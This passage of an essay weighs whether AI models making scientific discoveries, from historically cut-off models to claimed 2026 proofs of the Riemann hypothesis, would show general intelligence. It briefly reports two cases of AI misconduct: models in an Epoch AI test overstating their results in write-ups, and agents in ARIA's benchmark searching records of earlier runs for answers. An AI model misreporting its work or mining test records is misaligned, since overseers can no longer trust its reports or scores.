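Keeping later knowledge out is as difficult as finding enough earlier knowledge. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such facts get in through modern introductions and footnotes to old books, or through wrong dates in library catalogues. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such dating errors. Their catalogue sometimes dates a journal volume by the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can appear to be from before 1913.

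One version of TypewriterLM showed some real knowledge of only 0.6 per cent of events after 1913 (about 7 of 1,168), but it also showed knowledge of only 20.3 per cent of events before 1913, which its training text presumably covered well. If the model recalls later events that leaked into its training text as often as it recalls earlier ones, that text must describe about 3 per cent of the later events (0.6/20.3). This estimate is rough, because some of the model's answers may have been lucky guesses, but it shows that leaks can be undercounted when a model recalls little of its training text.

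Even a tiny leak could ruin a test on relativity. A single footnote explaining gravity as a curvature of space and time would reveal the step that took Einstein years, and an average over a thousand historical events would not detect the leak. Talkie cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because its cutoff comes fifteen years after general relativity.

Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge Talkie's answers, and an early version of Talkie began to write numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building every answer in their training examples from words in a historical document, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

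Telling a frontier model, one of the most capable available, to forget everything after 1911 is easy but doesn't work reliably. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that later knowledge is particularly hard to suppress when it is only indirectly connected to the question. A frontier model has been trained on many explanations of relativity, and also on a century of physics written by people who took relativity for granted. It might avoid Einstein's name and still choose the mathematics of curved spaces because that choice succeeds so often in its training data.

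Researchers are therefore left with models that are too weak and models that were trained on the answer. GPT-1900 would almost certainly fail to find general relativity even if language models can in principle make such discoveries, so its failure would be little evidence about frontier models. A frontier model's success would be equally uninformative, because it would almost certainly write down Einstein's equations even if it could not have discovered them.

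A historical model's failure would mean more if the model had first shown that it understood the physics of its own time. An examiner could give it problems from a 1910 textbook and go on to relativity only if it solved most of them. Levine and colleagues have taken a step in this direction by training a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie, but on web data. Talkie does worse than its twin on general knowledge, and about half of the gap disappears when they leave out questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. The two perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

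### Judging the answer

Even if a model had seen nothing written after its cutoff, someone who knows the later theory would have to judge its answers. Suppose a model with a 1901 cutoff writes that time has no meaning apart from an observer. A physicist might see the start of special relativity in this sentence, but philosophers had written similar things for centuries. It would be safer to ask for a number, because a model can't get the right figure by being vague. For example, general relativity implies that the Sun bends starlight passing its edge by 1.75 seconds of arc, while Einstein's 1911 paper gave about half of that.

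A judge who knows the answer may also be too strict. In 1913 Nordström's theory of gravity was a reasonable alternative to Einstein's work, and the starlight measurements that counted against it did not come until 1919. A machine that reached Nordström's theory from the evidence of 1911 would fail the Einstein Test, even though very few physicists could do the same.

A test that accepts only the original answer can miss other workable ones. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on problems based on 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. One model rewrote each paper's abstract as a problem, without the solution. Another then proposed a solution without internet access and revised it in response to criticism. The best solver, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced a workable solution to about 74 per cent of the problems. It matched the published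 solution in only about 19 per cent, and a rediscovery test would have counted only those matches.

The solvers did best when the answer used familiar methods. In one problem, the published solution was to move a standard model of memory into a curved, "hyperbolic" space, and two solvers found it independently. Another problem was to make AI agents work faster. The human researchers had borrowed an idea from computer chips, which save time by guessing the next instruction and starting on it early. Both solvers missed this and suggested routine improvements, such as storing earlier results. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to carry an idea from one field to another, which is how Darwin used Malthus.

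The figure of 74 per cent should be treated with some caution because the judge was a language model. Mishra and colleagues also tried replacing it with Qwen-235B, which was one of the solvers. Qwen's own success rate then rose from about 44 to 67 per cent, while its rediscovery rate stayed at about 8 per cent. Judges' ratings evidently differ much more on whether a solution would work than on whether it matches a known one. Twenty human experts also compared solutions to newer problems without knowing which came from a machine. Excluding ties, they rated the machine's solution more likely to work in 73.5 per cent of comparisons. But the experts often disagreed, and nobody tested the machines' proposals.

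### A method that the models had not seen

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI that required a working result, which is harder to fake than a plausible plan. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen SDPO to invent a training method, and measured how much it improved performance. The method could differ from SDPO but had to work as well.

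The models could use thousands of dollars of computing time to run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. This is much better evidence about capable models than anything from GPT-1900, because these models were strong and had not seen the answer. But it covers only one problem, which concerns an improvement in technique rather than a theory that reorganised a field.

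Tests of this type go out of date quickly. Epoch AI also tried two newer models whose training text already included SDPO, and they did better than the older pair but did not fully solve the task. Contamination therefore doesn't guarantee success on a test like this, since a model that has read about a method may still fail to make it work. With relativity, however, a model can copy the whole theory out of a textbook.

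### Invented worlds

Another way to keep the answer out of the training text is to invent the laws of nature. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, did this with its Albert Benchmark, which it describes in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). The benchmark has five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ completely from those on Earth, and ARIA keeps the details secret so that future models can't learn them.

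A system called Albert explores each world with three to six simulated instruments. It uses a language model in several roles. One proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the chosen experiment. This cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 and two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the world of cause and effect, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and all but one with GPT-5.5. It found no more than three of the five rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds with either model. Scores had risen sharply over the six months before ARIA published these results in June 2026, and more capable models have come out since. The results already contradict the view that language models can only repeat what they have read, since nobody had ever written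 down these rules.

ARIA's scoring is generous. It counts only the best of three runs in each world, so a model with a 1 in 5 chance of finding every rule in a single run would appear to do so about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). It also does not penalize wrong rules, so a theory with five correct rules and ten false ones would get full marks. Scientists would not treat such a theory as a discovery, because they could not tell which five rules to believe.

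The benchmark had its own contamination problem. In early trials, some agents found the records of previous runs and searched them for answers, so ARIA had to isolate each run. ARIA also cautions that the rules may unfairly favor language models if such models help design the worlds.

Albert's task is narrower than a scientist's because each world contains a handful of rules that the instruments can reveal, and Albert knows that there is something to find. Physicists in 1905 had a successful theory and no guarantee that anything was wrong with it. Jack Clark describes a test that comes closer to their situation. An agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of how heat flows through it and the result of one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments, and must then predict a measurement that it is not allowed to make. In some cases the simulator leaves out real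 physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample or heat that escapes through the sides, and the agent is not told. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled these cases reliably at their default settings. An agent has to trust its measurements over the theory it was given, although the missing physics is of a familiar kind.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Researchers can also avoid contamination by training a model only on simulated data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this approach to test whether a model that predicts planetary motion as well as Kepler did has also discovered Newtonian mechanics. They simulated planets around 10 million imaginary suns and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict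 the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

If the transformer had learned Newton's physics, it should have needed only a little extra training to work out the force on each planet. Vafa and colleagues gave it a small number of correct forces and asked for the rest, but its answers were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity implied by those answers. The program found a different law for each of five groups of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One said that the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the two masses, so distance has no effect. The program found Newton's law every time from the answers of a comparison model that was given the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

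Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 small intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. This encoding did not specify that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001, and the transformer learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

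Liu and colleagues replaced the intervals with ordinary coordinates and added small errors to the training data, so that the transformer learned to handle its own mistakes. The new version fitted an ellipse to each planet's past positions and continued the curve, which is Kepler's method. It began to represent forces, as Newton did, only when they also limited it to recent positions.

Newton's laws explain why a short memory helps. If a planet was at position **r**₀ a moment ago and is now at **r**₁, its next position after an equal time *t* is approximately

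**r**₂ = 2**r**₁ − **r**₀ + **a***t*²

The first two terms continue the straight line from **r**₀ through **r**₁. The last term adds the effect of the acceleration **a** due to gravity. For example, a planet that circles the Sun at distance 1 and speed 1 has an acceleration of 1 towards the Sun. If *t* is 0.2 and the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), the straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls the planet back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. A transformer given only two past positions can't extrapolate from a longer stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration to predict well.

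Liu and colleagues chose this restriction because they knew that, under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one. The restriction still helps, even though it is simple and doesn't mention gravity or an inverse-square law. Newton had similar help from Hooke, who in a 1679 letter divided a planet's motion into motion in a straight line and a pull.

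## Solving a set problem and founding a new theory

In letters of 1679 and 1680, Hooke asked Newton what curve a planet would follow under an inverse-square pull towards the Sun. Newton found the answer without having to think of the question. Many people who compare machines with Newton and Einstein now base the comparison on the difference between solving a set problem like this one and founding a new theory. In a set problem, someone has already stated the question, and experts agree on what would count as an answer. Someone who founds a new theory has to notice that there is something to explain, and often has to invent the concepts that explain it. On this view, an AI system can be superb at set problems and still lack what made Newton, Darwin and Einstein famous.

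### Zahavy's argument about the jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes his detailed theory of what machines lack from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted reasoning by what the reasoner has to work out. Someone who knows that rain wets the street, and that it rained, can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has seen many rainy nights and wet streets can infer the rule that rain wets the street, which is induction. Someone who knows the rule and finds the street wet can guess that it rained, which is abduction. The guess may be wrong, because a water main could have burst. Zahavy is interested in cases where the reasoner also has to invent the rule.

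Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but he argues that neither would have produced general relativity. Induction needs a mismatch between theory and data, and Newton's theory left almost none. In a century Mercury travels through about 538 million seconds of arc (415 orbits), and Newton's theory failed to explain only 43 seconds of arc in the turning of its orbit. A program designed only to fit the data would have gained little by rebuilding physics, and could have removed the error more simply by adding a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Deduction could not have supplied the equivalence principle, because that was one of the premises from which Einstein deduced the rest of the theory.

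That leaves abduction, the "jump" in Zahavy's title. In a letter to Solovine, Einstein drew this jump as a line from sense experience up to axioms. Zahavy argues that Einstein made it by simulating a physical sensation: he imagined someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space, recognised the feeling as the one gravity produces, and concluded that acceleration and gravity are the same thing. Zahavy considers a language model "structurally incapable" of this step because it has never had a physical sensation. His remedy is a world model, a program that simulates physical surroundings in which an AI system can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

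Zahavy limits the argument about physical simulation to the physical sciences, and he concedes that a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions of 1915. It might also have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. On this account, a current model might manage much of Einstein's work from 1913 to 1915, but not the step he took in 1907.

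The claim about physical sensation is the weakest step in Zahavy's argument. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, object that Planck did not need to imagine any bodily feeling to propose in 1900 that energy comes in lumps of size E = hν. They think he was forced to propose this because the older physics predicted an infinite energy, and that a machine needs some physical mechanism that penalizes its errors. Their history is doubtful, because Planck was trying to derive a formula he had fitted to new measurements, and the infinite energy became a standard argument only later. But the example counts against Zahavy on either account.

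Zahavy also understates what Einstein had to work with. By 1907 experiments had shown, to better than one part in ten million, that different materials fall at the same rate. This fact was consistent with Newton's theory, but only as a coincidence. Words can describe both this fact and how a person feels in an accelerating lift, so a model that has only read about them could in principle connect them.

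Experiments on abduction have had mixed results. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested models on invented worlds, so that they could not remember the answers. The models did well when a single hypothesis explained the observations. In harder cases they usually found hypotheses that explained everything, but often not the simplest ones. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tested whether models will abandon a habitual answer when the stated constraints rule it out. Several of fourteen models did so correctly on a set of 259 problems. ARIA's Albert system also found hidden rules in its simulated worlds. Together, these results suggest that "structurally incapable" is too strong. In all three cases, however, people had told the system that there was something to find.

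### New frameworks and new questions

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics by what is new in them.

| What is new | Human example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or capability | The transistor | Predicting how proteins fold |
| An equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for how dark matter concentrates |
| A mathematical framework or principle | The calculus | None by July 2026 |

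Shalyt and colleagues don't think the empty cell is due to a lack of creativity. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that overturned what experts believed about the game, and in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields. They say new ideas are easy to produce, and the hard part is judging which ones are worth pursuing. The best physicists do this by intuition, which they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. Developers also train models to give answers that most people find plausible, whereas a revolutionary idea looks wrong to experts in its field until it succeeds.

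The rows of the table overlap, as Shalyt and colleagues admit. In 1916, for example, Karl Schwarzschild published the solution of Einstein's equations for the space around a single spherical mass. His solution belongs in the top row because the theory already existed, but it also implied black holes and changed what physicists thought the theory was about.

Wolf cares more about the question than about the mathematics. He told Fortune (2025) that mastering Go is impressive but inventing such a game is harder, and that asking a truly original question is the scientific equivalent of inventing the game. He thinks current models are "yes-men on servers" and wants one that asks what nobody else has "thought of or dared to ask". Testing for this would be hard, because a model can produce a thousand original questions in an hour, but finding out which ones matter can take years.

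Altman's example of quantum gravity is undemanding by Wolf's standard. Physicists have tried to unite gravity with quantum mechanics since the 1930s, so a model that succeeded would be answering one of the best-known open questions in science. Altman's test also requires the model to explain why it chose the problem, which is closer to what Wolf wants. But a language model can write a fluent account of almost anything, and even a person's explanation, given afterwards, is weak evidence of how a discovery happened. In his letter of 1672, for example, Newton hid the complicated route by which he had reached his theory of colours.

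### Who chose the problems that AI has solved

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. It says that if such formulas magnify every small region by the same non-zero factor, other polynomials can undo them. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that the conjecture is false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. So people chose the problem and the model found the counterexample. Shalyt and colleagues add that the construction was hard to understand at first, and others worked backwards from it to a geometrical explanation.

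The Exponential Time Hypothesis also came from people. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it around 2000 for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. Under the hypothesis, the time must grow like *c*ⁿ, for some fixed *c* greater than 1, for any method. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) gave another refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input.

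This is the clearest case of a machine supplying the key idea. It also counts against the worry that models always drift towards the consensus, because many results in computer science had assumed that the hypothesis was true. But it was already clear that one sufficiently fast algorithm would refute it, and Lance Fortnow (October 2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's algorithm came with a computer-checked proof.

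*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of 50 problems that tested calculation more than the choice of question. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected them by asking other physicists for results they had worked out but never published. Each problem took a leading specialist about a day. GPT-6 Astra's answers matched nearly 90 per cent of the official ones. When the organisers asked it to find its mistakes in the rest, its response attributed the errors to the official answers, and it turned out to have solved 49 of the 50 problems. Each correct answer took a single prompt and cost less than three dollars on average.

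People chose all fifty problems, and each problem specified what to calculate. Astra had to find the method, and it could not have copied the solutions because they were unpublished. Raju does not plan a second version of the test. He told Kagan-Kans that it had reached the ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do", and that open research cannot be marked in the same way.

### The Riemann hypothesis

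Bernhard Riemann, whose geometry Einstein later used, proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. One version concerns a sum that adds log *p* for each prime *p* up to X, and again for each higher power of *p* up to X. The hypothesis is true if and only if this sum never differs from X by much more than √X. When X is a million, √X is 1,000 and the sum is about 999,587, which differs from X by about 413.

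Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days. Credit for the ideas is harder to divide between him and Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the letter in which Alpöge describes the work.

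The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a related problem, about curves in finite number systems. Stepanov wanted to show that a curve can't have too many points. He built a polynomial that is zero at every point, and zero *m* times over, in the way that (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros if one counts the repeats, so

number of points ≤ *d*/*m*

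If *d* is 1,000 and *m* is 20, there are at most 50 points. The ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, which is one reason the method did not carry over to Riemann's problem.

Alpöge writes that he was combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, an existing technique that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. A chain of theta lifts could imitate repeated zeros, with each lift standing for one repeat. Claude suggested that the chain should have √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge says that there were tens of such moments and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline starts with a result OpenAI had announced on 6 October, which was related to Stepanov's work. Alpöge set the direction, and Claude supplied at least one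 idea that amazed a specialist. Both relied on earlier work by other people and by OpenAI.

It is not yet clear whether the proof contains a new framework. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems because solving them should require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between two existing areas. Imitating repeated zeros with theta lifts looks like such a connection. It is hard to tell because the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks of the whole proof and found no errors. By 22 November he had written a 265-page guide for human readers, in which he still took thirteen of the steps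 on trust. Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but can't yet tell which of its ideas they will want to keep.

Claude has also found smaller questions for itself. In August 2026 Anthropic's staff asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved something new about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product. *How the one-half result was found* (Anthropic, 2026) transcribes the decisive part of the work, which lasted about three and a half hours. One copy of Claude told another to develop an idea. The second copy found that the idea did not work, and then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested.

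A transcript like this could help with the second half of the Altman–Deutsch criterion, since it was recorded at the time rather than recalled later. But the published version leaves out the model's thinking text, where one would look for its reasons for changing course.

### A claimed theory of quantum gravity

On 25 November 2026, five days after the Riemann announcement, a Stanford physicist named Chandrasekaran posted a preprint that claimed to quantise gravity and calculate the entropy of black holes. Its acknowledgements credit GPT-6 Astra. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both shared it online. If the claim had held up, it would have closely matched the example Altman gave Deutsch.

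The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim rejected it the next day. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, respects Chandrasekaran as a serious physicist but says that the preprint does not come close to establishing a theory. His first complaint is about its framework, canonical quantisation, which starts from general relativity and replaces its quantities with quantum operators. In ordinary arithmetic, position times momentum is the same in either order. For quantum operators,

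*xp* − *px* = *iħ*

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *i* is the square root of −1. A classical term such as *x*²*p*² can therefore become *x*²*p*², *p*²*x*² or *xp*²*x*, among others, and these lead to different quantum theories. Nothing guarantees that any of them will turn back into general relativity at large scales.

The usual version of this approach also has a problem with time, because one of its conditions makes the operator that normally drives change give zero, so nothing ever happens. Chandrasekaran gets round this by solving the conditions in the classical theory and quantising what is left. Oppenheim accepts the classical part but objects that there are many ways to do it, which will almost certainly lead to different quantum theories. He also says that the preprint merely assumes that its theory has the central symmetry of general relativity, which makes the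 choice of coordinates irrelevant to the physics. He adds that it never shows that any theory satisfies its assumptions.

He proposes that readers check any such paper for this symmetry, for a derivation of black hole entropy that counts the microscopic states, and for agreement with general relativity in the classical limit. He says the preprint fails the entropy check because it uses an older argument that does not count these states, and fails the classical limit check because it relies on an operator it never constructs. Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation. They found 21, and judged that the preprint solves one minor obstacle, avoids seven, handles six by assumption and does not mention the other seven.

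Oppenheim has a rival theory in which gravity is not quantised, so he is not a neutral referee, and he says he hasn't checked every detail of the agents' work. But his objections are specific enough for Chandrasekaran to answer them by supplying the missing steps. Even a successful version would have followed a programme that physicists laid out decades ago, and readers cannot tell from an acknowledgement which ideas came from the model.

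Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean. When Alpöge released 17 million lines of proof that no one had read, other people could confirm within a day that they proved the right statement. A theory of gravity has no such statement to check against, and specialists disagree about what it must explain. The main practical reason AI systems have advanced faster on set problems may be that developers can train a model on anything a computer can mark. Shalyt and colleagues note that Lean also works from fixed axioms, so it cannot show that the axioms need replacing. They propose a system that adopts temporary axioms, derives their consequences and treats each contradiction as a reason to revise them.

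### How sharp the distinction is

Newton, Darwin and Einstein all worked on questions that others had already asked, which makes them awkward examples for anyone who thinks that genius lies in finding the question. Wallis had tried to find the area of the circle before Newton did, and Halley came to Cambridge to ask Newton about orbits. In an 1836 letter to Lyell, the astronomer John Herschel called the replacement of extinct species by new ones the "mystery of mysteries", a phrase Darwin mentions in the first paragraph of the *Origin*. Lorentz and Poincaré had spent years trying to explain why no experiment could detect the Earth's motion through the ether.

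But even when many people share a question, most of the work may still remain. Every physicist knew about the magnet and the loop of wire, but Einstein was unusual in finding the two separate explanations unbearable. Herschel's mystery was similarly vague, and Darwin had to discover for himself that divergence and sterile insects needed explaining. He told Lyell that seeing smaller problems like these had been harder than solving them.

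New concepts often come out of set problems too. Schoolchildren learn that a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, this is no longer true:

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

and none of the four factors splits any further. In the 1840s the German mathematician Ernst Kummer met failures of this type while he was working on questions that other people had set, including Fermat's last theorem. To restore the rule he invented "ideal numbers", which later mathematicians developed into one of the basic concepts of algebra. Planck's lumps of energy also came out of a problem that his colleagues already recognised. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) holds that neither induction, deduction nor abduction alone accounts for new content in mathematics, though it keeps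 Zahavy's question of where new rules come from.

Solving a set problem and founding a new theory are better seen as points on a scale, based on how much of the problem is already defined. Raju's problems specified the quantity to calculate. The Riemann hypothesis specified the statement to prove but gave no hint of the method. Researchers have not even agreed on what a solution to quantum gravity must do. Darwin and Einstein are further along still, because part of their achievement was persuading others that there was a problem. AI systems have moved a long way along this scale in 2026, and no step on it differs so much from the previous one that a machine obviously could not take it.

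### Does the line move whenever machines cross it?

People have often named a task as the mark of real intelligence and then lost interest once a machine could do it. Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. People may now be treating the Riemann hypothesis the same way. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says it was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had recently speculated about 2050. Anyone who said in the spring that a proof would require new mathematics, and now says it was only a set problem, has changed their standard.

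This complaint doesn't apply to everyone who draws the distinction. Einstein and Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution", and Wolf published his essay in March 2025, more than a year before any of these proofs. It can also be right to drop a test after a machine has passed it. Deep Blue showed that a fast search can win at chess without any wider ability. Hofstadter's mistake was about what chess requires, and people who stopped treating chess as a measure of general intelligence were responding to new evidence.

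The complaint is fair against critics who never say what would satisfy them. Wolf's version could be made definite by requiring that a model pick a question its operators did not suggest, and that specialists who had no part in the work later take up the question or the concepts in the answer. Claude's result of August 2026 meets the first requirement in a small way, though only inside a problem that people had set. For the second, biologists needed 34 years to see what Mendel had done, and specialists could take just as long to notice a machine's best question.

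## Using geniuses to define general intelligence in machines

If a machine founded a new theory and specialists recognised it at once, they would still have to decide what this showed about the machine. According to premise 5, a landmark discovery shows the same thing about a machine as about a person.

### Construct validity

A construct, in psychology, is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A test lacks construct validity if it fails to measure the construct it is meant to measure. It can cover too little of the construct, like a driving test held in an empty car park. It can also measure something else, like a mathematics exam in difficult English that gives low marks to good mathematicians who read English badly.

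A landmark discovery is a flawed test of general intelligence because it is one task in one field, and because success also depends on luck, the number of attempts and, for a machine, whether the answer has leaked into its training text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), adds that an AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

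Narrow content is less of a problem with people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so even a vocabulary test gives some information about a person's arithmetic ability. Premise 5 assumes the same is true of machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence mostly without referring to the research on human tests.

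There is some evidence of a similar pattern in machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which the abilities of many AI systems rose with the computing power used to train them. But two scores can rise together without being equally high. Suppose that three successive models solve 40, 70 and 98 per cent of a set of maths problems and complete 2, 8 and 21 per cent of a set of paid jobs. Each model is better than the last at both tasks, yet the third solves almost all the maths problems and fails at nearly four in five of the jobs.

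### Whether general intelligence requires a landmark discovery

One half of the strong conclusion is that every machine with general intelligence can make a landmark discovery. Almost everyone would fail this test. If one person in a million makes such a discovery, the other 999,999 would not count as generally intelligent. Einstein would not have counted either in 1904, when he was 25 and had published nothing of great importance.

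Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego made a similar argument in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for their university, they divide the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third, "superhuman" tier, which few people reach, includes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The four researchers conclude that current language models meet the first two tiers and therefore have general intelligence if individual humans do.

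*Turing cycles (2026)*, a blog post about the article, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because general intelligence can come in degrees, while people usually treat AGI as a threshold. The comparison with individual humans is a good argument that nobody needs to make a landmark discovery to be generally intelligent, but it does not establish that a second-tier model can match people at everything else they do.

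Hassabis applies the standard to the human brain's design instead of to individuals. In January 2026, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz suggested to him that a system with the creative powers of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because people have had all of these powers: "It's rare, but it's possible with the human brain architecture." He thinks the best humans show what that architecture can do, so a general machine should match its whole range. He reserves "superintelligence" for abilities that no human has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

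This reply deals with the 999,999. Someone who discovers nothing doesn't show that the human brain can't make discoveries, just as a slow runner doesn't show that human legs can't run a mile in four minutes. But it is unclear what should count as the design in a machine. If one machine has to do physics like Einstein, compose like Mozart and, as Hassabis adds, move like an elite athlete, it must do what no single person has ever done. If a type of network is enough, the standard is much easier to meet. Engineers already use transformers to generate video, write programs and prove theorems, and a collection of specialised transformers might one day cover the range of human abilities without any of them being general.

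Hassabis could answer that each human brain starts out able to learn physics, music or almost anything else. He told Kantrowitz that learning is "synonymous with intelligence". This is the best version of his argument, though the evidence on ability makes it doubtful that every child could have become an Einstein. The argument also supports testing how well a machine learns unfamiliar subjects, which would be quicker and more direct than waiting for a new theory of gravity.

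### Whether a landmark discovery is enough

The other half of the strong conclusion is that every machine that makes a landmark discovery has general intelligence. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold can't solve other kinds of problems. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes it as superhuman but narrow.

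A defender of premise 5 can reply that AlphaFold solved a problem it was given and did not create a theory. But a narrow program could find even the equations of general relativity if its makers gave it the right framework. In 1971 the mathematician David Lovelock proved that if gravity is the curvature of four-dimensional spacetime, and its equations conserve energy and momentum and use no derivatives beyond the second, then they must be Einstein's, apart from one extra constant. A program that only listed candidate equations and checked them against these conditions could find Einstein's, though most of the credit would belong to the people who chose the conditions.

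General-purpose models can attempt far more tasks than AlphaFold, but their performance is very uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that only about 21 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's work on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, was at least as good as a professional's. Hassabis calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* gives his example of systems that solve olympiad problems but make mistakes on elementary ones.

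People's abilities are also uneven, but more predictably than those of machines. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI, which Morris and colleagues list: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in any kitchen, write a bug-free 10,000-line program, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Most adults can do the first three but neither of the last two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 put the proof of Fermat's last theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, but it can't cook in a kitchen. An examiner could correctly assume that nearly anyone who can do the hard tasks can also do the easy ones, but that assumption would be wrong for this model.

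### The same system under other definitions

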